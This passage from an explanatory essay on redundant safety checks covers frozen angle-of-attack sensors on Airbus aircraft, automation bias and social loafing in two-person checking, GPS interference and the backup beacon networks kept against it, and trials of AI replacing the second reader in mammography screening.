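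The rule is sensible when sensors fail for unrelated reasons. Two sensors that break separately will seldom stick at the same wrong angle, so agreement between two is good evidence that both are right. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the sensors can fail from a shared cause. The same rinse and the same cold air stopped two of the three Perpignan sensors during steady flight, when they were measuring nearly the same angle, so they continued to agree as the true angle changed. The third sensor provided an independent measurement, but the computers treated its disagreement as a sign that it had failed.

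The captain began the low-speed check at about 4,000 feet, although the Airbus manual specifies 14,000. He slowed the plane and waited for the protection to activate. It should have stopped the plane from slowing further at 107 knots. Seven seconds later, at 99 knots, the stall warning sounded. It was triggered by sensor 3, which is part of the standby system and could set off the alarm by itself. The captain responded as he had been trained to for an approaching stall, but the automatic trim had moved the tail surface to its full nose-up position while the plane was slowing. At full thrust, the nose rose too far and he could not hold it down. The plane hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning.

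The crew had other ways to find out that the protection was not working. The written check programme listed minimum speeds for the plane's weight, but nobody read them out. These speeds did not depend on the sensors, whereas the limits on the pilots' screens did, and the frozen sensors had made those limits too low. As an independent check, the computers also estimated the plane's weight from its angle of attack, compared the result with the takeoff weight minus the fuel burned, and displayed the message CHECK GW (gross weight) when the two differed. The crew did not notice the message, and inferring from it that two sensors had frozen would have taken considerable insight.

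The BEA attributed the accident mainly to the crew's improvised demonstration and their failure to stop it in time, as well as to the blocked sensors. If the crew had followed the manual, they would have had 10,000 more feet in which to recover. The protection failed because of the blocked sensors, but the crew tested it so low, and without reference speeds, in large part because of how the flight was planned and flown.

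Pilots and engineers in the BEagle and colleagues discussion disagreed over whether Airbus could have done better. Some thought an aircraft should detect when two of its three sensors have failed. Others replied that no general method can distinguish two faulty sensors that agree from two good ones. They were right about choosing between the sensors, but one contributor pointed out that the plane could still have warned the crew that the three disagreed. The computers used that disagreement only to decide which source to ignore.

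### The same fault with time to think

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people aboard took off from Bilbao in Spain, and two of its three sensors froze during the climb. The protection activates at a smaller angle as a plane flies faster. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot near 31,000 feet, the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees was 0.3 degrees above the limit, so the software pushed the nose down. The plane was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet by pulling hard on his control stick, and had to keep pulling for most of the next hour.

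About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected the data from sensor 3, the only one that was working. The plane's fault display showed a message about sensor 3. Technicians on the ground, whom the crew had contacted by text, suggested looking up the three readings and switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew switched it off, found that this made no difference and switched it back on. Like the computers, the technicians had started with the sensor that disagreed with the other two.

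The technicians then looked at the values themselves, which the plane had also sent automatically. Sixteen minutes after the crew's first attempt, they wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off unit 2, which disabled the protection. The plane flew normally again and landed safely. The BFU does not record how the technicians reached their conclusion. But a real angle of attack keeps changing as a plane manoeuvres, so a constant reading is suspicious even when another sensor agrees with it.

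The crew survived because they had altitude, fuel and somebody on the ground who could see all three readings. Afterwards, Airbus told pilots to switch off two of the three units if the protection activated wrongly. *Angle of Attack Sensors* (2015), an order from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, required airlines to replace sensors.

Adding more sensors of the same type does not protect against a fault that affects all of them. On an Airbus A330, all of the angle-of-attack sensors became blocked during a single climb, so the computers had no correct reading. EASA (2012) suspected the conic plates, which were fitted to all of the sensors. Protection against this kind of fault requires a measurement that works differently, such as the weight comparison at Perpignan, or ground radio beacons when satellite navigation fails.

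### Two pilots and one automated aid

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. On Lion Air flight 610, the captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's, and the first officer asked an air traffic controller what altitude the radar display showed. Controllers normally see the altitude that the plane transmits, so the answer could repeat one of the two disputed readings. Under the FAA's revised checklist, pilots select the reliable transmitter to keep wrong altitudes from reaching controllers.

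A second person ought to help most when a machine fails silently, because two people have two chances to notice. In Skitka's earlier experiment, students working alone with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events for which it gave no alert. If two people missed events independently at that rate, both would miss only about 17% of them.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals on simulated flight tasks in which an automated aid sometimes failed. People make an *error of omission* when they fail to respond to an event because the aid has not pointed it out, and an *error of commission* when they follow the aid's instruction although other instruments contradict it. Crews made both kinds of error about as often as individuals did.

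The researchers also varied the instructions. Training that explained automation bias and the errors it causes reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction prompts trained people to recall their training and check the gauges. When the aid stays silent, nothing prompts them, so they would have to keep checking the gauges all the time. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training does not prevent automation bias, and this result is a partial exception.

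These crews were students with no experience of working together and no airline procedures for dividing the work. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues therefore studied professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), and again found that a second crew member did not protect against these errors. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research as a whole and also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

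The experiments don't show that a second pilot is unnecessary. Two pilots share a workload that might overwhelm one, and either can land the plane if the other falls ill. The experiments concern only the chance that one person will notice an automated system's mistake when the other has not.

### How shared responsibility reduces effort

Crews may have done no better than individuals because both people find the same events hard to notice, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made mistakes on the same parts of a problem. Or each person may look less carefully because the other is there, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by recording how much each person checks, but not by counting the crew's errors.

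Cymek and colleagues found that people in a simulated chemical plant checked less when they believed they had a partner. These people had the same screens and data as those working alone, so the drop suggests that they made less effort.

How far can effort fall before a second person adds nothing? Suppose one person working alone catches a share d of the errors, and each of two partners catches a smaller share e. If they miss errors independently, both miss a share (1 − e)² of them. The pair does no better than the person alone when this equals 1 − d, which gives:

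e = 1 − √(1 − d)

In the chemical plant, people working alone checked 78% of the diagnoses, so having a partner would bring no benefit if each partner checked only 53%. The partners each checked 59%, which is close enough to 53% to explain why working in pairs helped only a little.

| People sharing the check | Share each must cover to equal one person who covers 78% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 53% |
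| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 26% |

The table is moderately encouraging, since each partner has to become about a third less diligent before the second one adds nothing. The margin is smaller if the partners tend to skip the same items. With a correlation of 0.25 between their omissions, the break-even point for two people rises from 53% to about 60%.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this kind of reasoning to the guarding of nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argued that extra guards can leave a site no safer, or even less safe, if each leaves the work to the others. Each new guard might also help a thief from the inside, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Sagan's argument shows how extra people could do harm, but not how often they do. That depends on how much effort people withhold, which has to be measured in each setting.

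The partner can also be a robot. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 people look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot appeared to have inspected already. Of the five defects the robot had missed, people who believed they were working with it found an average of 3.3, against 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups had looked over nearly the whole surface of the boards, so people in the robot group seem to have paid less attention to what they were looking at.

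This kind of loss is hard for an organisation to see. In the chemical plant, a supervisor could have counted the skipped checks in the computer's records. But in the circuit-board study, a record of which areas people had inspected would have shown hardly any difference between the groups. The surest way to detect the loss is to plant known defects and count how many of them people find.

### Pilots who felt responsible

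Some evidence suggests that people check more when they feel that the result depends on them. For *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator whose automated systems occasionally failed. Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

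That comparison can't show that the feeling caused the checking. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible, and the researchers made the comparison only after the planned one had failed. The pilots' recollections were also not always reliable. Some remembered seeing supporting signs that had never been there.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) provides firmer support from an experiment with students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told different groups that they would have to justify different aspects of their work. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds than other participants. Because the researchers assigned the responsibility, differences in character are an unlikely explanation.

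The instruction may have worked on students and not on pilots because airline pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so another reminder adds little. If so, accountability would help most among people who don't currently expect to answer for theirs. This also suggests that making each partner answerable for a separate result, instead of holding the pair jointly responsible, could reduce loafing. The studies of crews did not test that arrangement over months of routine work.

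Failures are far more frequent in the laboratory than in flight, which is another reason for caution about all of these results. In Skitka's first study the aid failed a dozen times in a single session, while an airline pilot may go a whole career without seeing two sensors freeze at the same angle. The studies may therefore understate the problem, because people who have never seen a system fail have less reason to check it. But they may also overstate it, because students in a simulator, unlike pilots in flight, are in no danger if they miss an alarm.

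## Ground beacons kept as a backup to satellite navigation

Before satellite navigation, pilots navigated using radio beacons on the ground. GPS is more accurate, and it lets aircraft fly straight to their destinations instead of from beacon to beacon. Most flights now have little need for the beacons, which still cost money to maintain, but the United States and Europe have each decided to keep part of their networks as a backup. However, the United States shut down Loran-C, the backup system aboard the *Royal Majesty*, in 2010.

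### Jamming and spoofing

GPS satellites orbit about 12,500 miles (20,000 km) above the Earth, and their signals are very weak by the time they arrive. A working paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, lists space weather and radio interference as the most likely threats to these signals. Either can affect every receiver in a region at once, no matter who made it, whereas a broken beacon affects only the aircraft within its range.

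In January 2026, a disturbance in the upper atmosphere disrupted WAAS, the American service that refines GPS positions for precise landing approaches by aircraft. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a storm detector tripped on 21 January and aircraft lost vertical guidance throughout the service's coverage area. Pilots could notice this failure because they lost the guidance instead of following a signal that might have been wrong.

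Radio interference takes two forms. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals with noise. The receiver usually reports that it has no usable signal, and the crew can turn to a backup. *Spoofing* imitates the satellite signals, so the receiver calculates a false position that looks valid and may give no warning. A backup then helps only if someone compares it with the GPS position while everything still seems normal.

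In the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, report that crews get no early warning of interference with satellite navigation. Crews rely on a message reporting the loss of GPS or on odd behaviour, such as a map that shifts or a clock that shows the wrong time. Interference has also set off false warnings of high ground. In very severe cases, it has disrupted the flights that inspectors make to calibrate ground beacons, so even the beacons are not fully independent of the satellites.

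Incidents in which aircraft lost the GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, according to airline-industry data in Agence Europe's *EASA and IATA publish comprehensive plan to mitigate risk of interference*. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites an ICAO count of 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, and a separate estimate that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The two figures may be compatible, since one event can affect many flights, but the total depends heavily on whether one counts events or flights.

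A single GPS disturbance can affect many aircraft. On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming disrupted dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands, according to Noëth (2026), in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*. In another case that came to light that month, about 140 aircraft reportedly lost GPS temporarily near the British coast. British authorities were investigating possible Russian involvement, according to a Greek news report by Πανούσης (2026), *Ρωσικό πολεμικό πλοίο ύποπτο για παρεμβολές σε 140 πτήσεις των British Airways*.

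GPS interference also affects ships. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime-data company Windward counted roughly 970 ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Gulf. A month earlier, the container ship *MSC Antonia* had run aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea, which Windward attributed to GPS interference. Windward relied on the ship's tracking broadcasts, which can show that the GPS position was wrong but not whether the officers were checking it against another source.

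### The American minimum network

The main American beacons for small aircraft are VORs (very high frequency omnidirectional ranges). Each transmits a signal that lets a receiver calculate the aircraft's direction from the beacon. In 2011 the FAA proposed keeping only a "minimum operational network" of them in case GPS failed. Aviation Week's *Wither Analog NavAids?* quotes Ric Peri of the Aircraft Electronics Association, who said the FAA knew it needed a backup. GPS belongs to the Defense Department, so the FAA had committed to a system it didn't control. The old beacons were already in place, and no modern alternative was ready.

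The FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016) explains how planners chose which beacons to keep. They first selected airports so that a pilot anywhere in the 48 contiguous states would have a suitable one within 100 nautical miles (185 km), which is 50 minutes' flying at 120 knots. A suitable airport had to have a landing approach that worked without GPS, radar, or other radio equipment that a small plane might lack. If two neighbouring airports qualified, the planners generally picked the one that needed fewer beacons.

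They then added beacons until aircraft would have a signal everywhere at 5,000 feet above the ground and higher. They also kept most of the beacons in the western mountains, and those that the military and ocean routes needed. They aimed to meet these conditions with as few beacons as possible.

Fewer beacons could still cover the country because the FAA extended the distance at which pilots may rely on each one. At 5,000 feet, it planned to raise this distance from 40 to 70 nautical miles. Area grows with the square of distance, so each beacon would cover (70/40)², or about three times as much ground. In flat country with no need for overlap, about a third of the beacons would be enough. But mountains block signals and the landing approaches need particular beacons, so the FAA planned to keep 594 of 896, or about two-thirds, according to its *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025).

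By April 2026 the FAA had closed 215 of the roughly 300 beacons it planned to close, and Lawrence announced that the programme would end in July because of "funding constraints and agency prioritization". Stopping early leaves more beacons standing, but the programme was also supposed to ensure that the remaining beacons covered the country, and that work was incomplete.

The programme's own team reported in FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026) that test flights had shown coverage to be more limited than planned, and that gaps remained because the programme was "ending prematurely". With so many beacons out of service or restricted in different ways, the team thought it unreasonable to expect every pilot to work out where the gaps were, so it proposed shading them on charts. Without such a warning, a pilot might discover a gap only after losing GPS.

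The equipment is also wearing out. Most of these beacons are more than 30 years old, and Lawrence reports that the FAA has no contract to buy replacements. The agency can't afford to develop a full replacement and is considering, among other options, taking parts from some beacons to repair others. Keeping a backup therefore requires further funding in later budgets, which may be harder to secure than the original decision to keep it.

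Airliners have a different backup, *distance-measuring equipment* (DME). An aircraft sends a radio pulse, a ground station replies, and the aircraft's computer converts the delay into a distance. The computer then combines distances from two stations with data from onboard motion sensors to calculate a position. Airliners can therefore keep flying direct routes without GPS, whereas a pilot using VORs has to go back to flying from beacon to beacon.

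The FAA is expanding this network with about 125 new stations, of which 17 were in place by July 2025. It aims to finish high-altitude coverage in 2027, with enough overlap that no single failed station leaves a gap, and to finish coverage around the 62 busiest airports in 2035. This network is the airlines' backup, and the one for small planes is shrinking. Giving airlines priority makes some sense, since airliners carry far more people and an outage at a major airport would be very expensive, but it leaves private pilots with the older, patchier system.

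The FAA is keeping radars in case a GPS disruption affects the positions that aircraft broadcast, whereas the Great Barrier Reef's traffic service closed most of its radar stations.

### Europe's plan

The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, reported in *EU Calls for Non-Space Backup Systems* (2018) that the European Commission had published a plan in March 2018 stating that satellites should "not be the sole source" of position and timing for critical uses. But that same year, the EU published a regulation to move most flights to newer navigation methods that depend mainly on satellites. The regulation forbids the older beacon-based procedures from 6 June 2030, except in contingencies such as a satellite outage. EASA's *Transition to performance-based navigation (PBN) operations* says a network of ground aids will remain for these cases.

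The regulation also restricts the most common form of the *instrument landing system* (ILS), which guides aircraft down to a runway with radio beams from the ground. EASA has since confirmed that the restrictions have harmful effects, especially on ILS approaches, and its *ToR RMT.0761* begins a revision of the rule. Airlines and air traffic organisations have also complained about closures elsewhere. AAPA and CANSO told Asian and Pacific regulators in *Safeguarding Navigational Safety and Operational Resilience Amidst Increasing GNSS Interference* (2025) that interference had forced aircraft to divert from airports without a working ILS. They asked countries to reconsider closures planned on the assumption that satellite signals would remain reliable.

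EUROCONTROL is designing a minimum network of VORs, DME stations and other equipment for all of Europe. Its *Minimum Operating Network Concept and Design Criteria* treats closures and backup as parts of one plan, which national authorities will adapt to local conditions. The network is supposed to keep flights safe during a satellite navigation outage, but not necessarily to maintain normal traffic levels.

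Sources disagree about what will exist by 2030, the date often given for this network. RNT Foundation's *Europe establishing VOR & DME MON to combat GNSS interference* (2025) describes an effort to establish it by then. In Dubois's *Eurocontrol To Define Resilient Navigation Infrastructure By 2030*, the head of the EUROCONTROL unit responsible says countries are to define the network by 2030 and build it by 2040. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *CNS roadmap*, part of the EU's long-term plan for air traffic, puts completion in 2035. It is safest to treat 2030 as the date for a design. In the meantime, EASA and EUROCONTROL planned to make better use of existing beacons during 2026, but acknowledge that some areas already have few.

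### The closure of Loran-C

VORs and DME stations serve aircraft over short distances. Loran-C covered much larger areas and served ships as well. Its ground stations sent synchronised pulses, and a receiver calculated its position from the differences in their arrival times. Loran-C signals were far stronger than GPS signals at the receiver, so they were much harder to jam. Because they came from the ground on a different frequency, a fault in the satellites could not affect them.

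The Obama administration called the system obsolete and expected to save about $190 million over five years by closing it. The US Coast Guard, which ran the stations, said that neither the armed forces nor the transport sector still needed it. The Coast Guard ended the main American transmissions on 8 February 2010. Aviation Week attributes the closure to high maintenance costs and declining use.

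A panel of experts had advised the government to do the opposite. The panel, chaired by Bradford Parkinson, who had led the development of GPS, unanimously recommended upgrading Loran-C to *eLoran*, a version with better timing and corrections for local errors, and keeping it as the national backup to GPS for 20 years. With those corrections, eLoran can locate a ship near a harbour to within about 20 metres.

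The United States has not built an eLoran system. Around 2020, a former FAA manager told Aviation Week that there had been "a lot of talk but no funding". Lawrence's 2026 overview of the FAA's navigation programmes covers VORs, DME, landing systems and military beacons, but not eLoran. In 2023, the British government said it would develop a proposal for a national eLoran system.

Low use was a weak reason for closing Loran-C as a backup. People seldom need a backup while the main system works, so the number of users was a poor measure of its value in an outage. But Loran-C could help only ships and aircraft that carried a receiver, and fewer carried one every year. The FAA had an easier choice with VORs, because many aircraft already had the receivers and airports already had the procedures.

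The two systems also differed in how easily the government could shrink them. The FAA could close a third of its VORs and still plan to cover the country. A Loran receiver needed signals from several widely spaced stations at once, so closing a few stations would have left receivers across large areas unable to determine their position. That made it harder to settle on a smaller, cheaper version of Loran.

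### The case for closure

Keeping every beacon would have been wasteful. Early in the American programme, the magazine Flying reported that more than 95% of VORs were past their economic service life and that replacing them would cost $1 billion. Aviation Week's *Europe Mandates Use Of Satellite Augmentation For Aircraft Navigation* reported that France had closed or was about to close 50 of its 100 basic ILS installations. This saved €5 million a year, a third of the country's budget for navigation equipment. France is also cutting its VORs from 84 to 51 by 2030.

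These savings need not reduce safety much. An earlier European research project concluded in its *Final Project Report* that about half of all VORs could be closed. Closing one of several beacons that cover the same area removes little protection, but closing the last one removes the independent check altogether. The argument for closure is therefore strong for many individual beacons and much weaker for a whole network. France still plans to keep basic ILS at 38 airports in case satellites fail on a large scale.

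A backup may not work when people need it if nobody practises with it. The FAA advises pilots to fly a VOR or ILS approach regularly, and stresses that they should not load the VOR approach into their GPS. A pilot who did so could follow satellite guidance all the way down while believing that he was practising without it. The FAA also lets private pilots with WAAS receivers fly without any other navigation equipment, so some of the pilots the VOR network is meant to protect may be unable to use it.

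Lack of practice may be a bigger problem in Europe. If the 2030 restrictions stay as they are, an airline crew's first use of some beacon-based procedures outside a simulator might be during an outage. Simulators currently offer little help because few, if any, can reproduce satellite interference, according to EASA and EUROCONTROL. The two organisations hope to change that by 2028 and are still assessing whether to make training compulsory.

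A backup can also be unusable because something it depends on has failed. Just after midnight on 14 May 2026, the crew of an air ambulance in New Mexico told a controller that they had lost GPS. The military was jamming it nearby, as the FAA had warned pilots. According to *NTSB* (Ryan, 2026), a summary of the preliminary investigation, the crew asked to use the ground-based instrument landing system (ILS) at their destination, Ruidoso, instead of a satellite approach. But the airport's automated weather system was out of service, and the rules did not authorise the ILS approach without a local air-pressure setting. Three other aircraft in the area also lost GPS, and one needed extra help identifying a ground beacon.

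About eight minutes after reporting the loss of GPS, the crew said they could see Ruidoso and would land by eye. The plane hit a mountainside, killing all four people aboard. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) quotes a retired airline pilot, John Cox, who said that losing GPS "should not result in the loss of an airplane". He is probably right that something else went wrong, and a crash during a visual approach is poor evidence against ground beacons. But the crew could not have learned from a list of working beacons that the ILS approach was unavailable that night. They had to connect a notice about the airport's weather system with a note in the published approach procedure.

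## Breast screening with AI in place of a second reader

European guidelines for breast screening recommend that two radiologists read every *mammogram*, an X-ray of the breast. Most of this work is confirming that healthy women don't have cancer. At five British services, screening found cancer in about 8 of every 1,000 women. The UK also has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026).

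Some clinics in the United States and Hungary already use AI to read mammograms, as does the screening programme of the Danish capital region, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Researchers can study the effects more thoroughly than a navigator's habits, because most missed cancers are eventually diagnosed.

### From two readings to one decision

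In *double reading*, two people examine the same image, and each decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the decision goes to another reader or a panel, a step called *arbitration*. Some British services also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall.

*Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom screening identifies, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. A programme that recalls more women usually gains sensitivity and loses specificity. Arbitration has the opposite effect because it cancels many of the recalls that only one reader wanted. This spares healthy women an alarming visit but may discard a true finding.

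To measure sensitivity, researchers need to know which cancers screening did not find. Their main evidence is *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. Because these diagnoses depend on neither reader, they provide an independent check on both. Not every interval cancer is a reading mistake, since some tumours grow quickly and were invisible at screening. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial described below, told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

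In human double reading, the second reader's judgment is often not fully independent of the first's. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied five British services, and at four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Seeing that decision can sway a person but not an AI that receives only the images, so the AI may be a more independent check on the first reader than the colleague it replaces.

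### The Swedish trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial that randomly assigned half of 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading and half to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Under the rules in the trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total. Radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

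Using AI in place of a second reader removed about nine in ten second readings. If a tenth of examinations are still read twice, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a saving of 45%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports an actual saving of 44.2%.

Removing most second readings did not raise the number of missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

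The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so even the unfavourable end was within the limit. Chance could easily produce a 12% difference, so the trial is better evidence that AI did no harm than that it prevented interval cancers. *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) nevertheless presents the 12% as a reduction that AI achieved.

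Sensitivity rose mainly because screening found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. That is 1.4 more, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so many of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next round. Some would have been found at that round, and earlier treatment may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is *overdiagnosis*. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which is mildly reassuring because confined cancers are more often harmless. Sánchez notes that the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

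### What the remaining reader saw

Radiologists in the AI group saw the AI's risk score and its marks on suspicious areas. MASAI therefore compared two unaided radiologists with a package in which software selected who needed a second reader, marked possible tumours and set a default for the riskiest cases. The trial cannot separate the effects of these three functions. The marks may have helped radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have missed. But when the AI missed a cancer, the only person reading the image saw a low score and no mark.

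The trial is therefore strong evidence that one radiologist and the AI together missed no more cancers than two radiologists did. It is only weak evidence about independence, because it did not measure how far the radiologist's errors had come to match the AI's (ρ in the calculation for two checks). To measure that, the researchers would have needed each radiologist's opinion before the AI's result appeared.

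The radiologists also knew which group each woman was in, so a single reader knew that no colleague would look at the image. People in Cymek's chemical plant experiment checked more when they believed they were alone, and a similar effect may have helped the single readers here. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona who commented on the trial for Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that it tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The results may not apply to radiologists who learned the job with AI marks on every image.

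*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. Cases that the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI alone found 0.98 times as many, which met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. One strong source roughly matched two weaker ones here, although the second radiologist's reading was available throughout for comparison.

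### What arbitration discards

Warren and colleagues examined what happens after the AI and a human reader disagree. They used mammograms, mostly from 2016, from two London screening centres, covering 45,602 women after exclusions, and had records of which women developed cancer in the following 39 months. One version of the screening process used the original decisions of two human readers. The other kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of an AI system made by Google, whose staff also took part in the research.

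The two versions produced 8,732 cases for arbitration. Pairs drawn from 22 practising readers decided these cases at their usual workstations. They could see any earlier mammograms of the woman and the human readers' notes. In the AI version, they also saw boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas.

After arbitration, the two versions performed about equally well. Sensitivity was 49.2% and specificity 96.8% with the AI, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% with two humans. Sensitivity looks low beside the Swedish figures because the calculation includes every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, even those found at the next screening. The AI version led to 53% more arbitrations but required about 40% less reading time.

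The equal totals conceal a large loss during arbitration. Some of the women had cancers that the original screening did not find, and the AI flagged many more of them than the second human reader had:

| Cancers diagnosed later | Stage | Flagged by two humans | Flagged by human plus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between screening rounds (136) | Before arbitration | 21 (15.4%) | 44 (32.4%) |
| | After arbitration | 8 (5.9%) | 12 (8.8%) |
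| At the next round (235) | Before arbitration | 30 (12.8%) | 80 (34.0%) |
| | After arbitration | 13 (5.5%) | 19 (8.1%) |

Replacing the second reader with the AI added 73 of these women to the list of possible recalls, but arbitration reduced the gain to 10. The AI had supplied information that the human readers lacked, and the arbitrators discarded most of it. Warren and colleagues concluded that the change did not lead to earlier detection.

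### Why the panels overruled the AI

The arbitrating pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The researchers could compare the AI's boxes with the true location of the cancer in 84 of these cases. In 36, the boxes were in the wrong place, so the AI was right about the woman only by luck, and the readers were right to reject what it had marked. In 44, the AI had marked the cancer correctly, although in 20 of those it had also marked harmless areas. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located only one of each woman's cancers.

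The extra marks may have discouraged the readers. These 93 cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Previous mammograms may have had a similar effect. Three-quarters of the 93 women had a previous mammogram, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version. A reader who saw no change since the last visit had a reason to dismiss the AI's mark, and knew that the AI could not compare the images. The AI also calculated a score for each mark but did not display it, so readers could not tell high-scoring marks from low-scoring ones.

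A more basic problem is that the readers in arbitration had much the same training as the first reader and were looking at the same images. If a tumour is too subtle for people to recognise, having more people look at it is unlikely to confirm it, yet a different kind of reader is most valuable for these tumours. Unlike the voting rule that ignored the one working sensor at Perpignan, arbitration has readers examine the evidence again, but it can also lose a correct minority finding when the readers share a blind spot.

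In ScreenTrustCAD, consensus panels recalled 14.2% of the women whom one radiologist alone had flagged, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. The panels therefore found about 5 cancers for every 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist and about 10 for every 1,000 flagged by the AI. The gap among recalled women was smaller but still large for invasive cancers, at 3.07% against 13%, as Diagnostic Imaging reports in *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

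These figures suggest that the panels demanded stronger evidence for the AI's findings than for a colleague's. The panels may still have picked out the few AI findings that mattered and correctly rejected the rest, so the figures do not prove that they dismissed many cancers. The investigators planned to check this by counting interval cancers among the women whom the panels did not recall.

### The case for overruling

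The readers in the British study had good reason to be sceptical of the AI. Of the 8,732 cases they judged, 8,148 involved women without cancer. The AI had wrongly flagged 3,124 of these women, and the readers correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them. Including the 93 mistakes, the readers overruled the AI 2,400 times and were right 96% of the time.

Accepting the AI's view in all 2,400 cases would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer, compared with about four in the AI version as tested. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%. In many of the additional cancer cases, doctors following the AI's boxes would have looked at the wrong part of the breast. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that when AI replaced one reader, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The largest rises came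 from studies that recalled a woman whenever either the human or the AI flagged her.

Deferring to the AI more often is therefore an inefficient way to keep its correct findings. Warren and colleagues suggest showing readers its confidence in each mark, giving it access to previous mammograms, and telling readers which of its past warnings turned out to be right. In ordinary practice, readers learn more about needless recalls than about missed cancers. A needless recall becomes apparent at the follow-up appointment, while a cancer that the panel dismissed may not surface for three years, and whoever dismissed it may never hear of it.

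They also suggest offering some women additional imaging or an earlier appointment. This would bring new evidence to the disagreement, which another look at the same mammogram cannot do.

The experiment may overstate how often readers would overrule the AI in practice. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and no woman's treatment depended on their decisions. By the end, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Readers who had used the system for years might give more weight to its correct warnings, but they might also accept more of its false ones.

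### Cancers that only one pair found

Kelly and colleagues tested the same AI on a larger group of 115,973 women from five British services, including the two London centres. Working alone, it flagged 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%.

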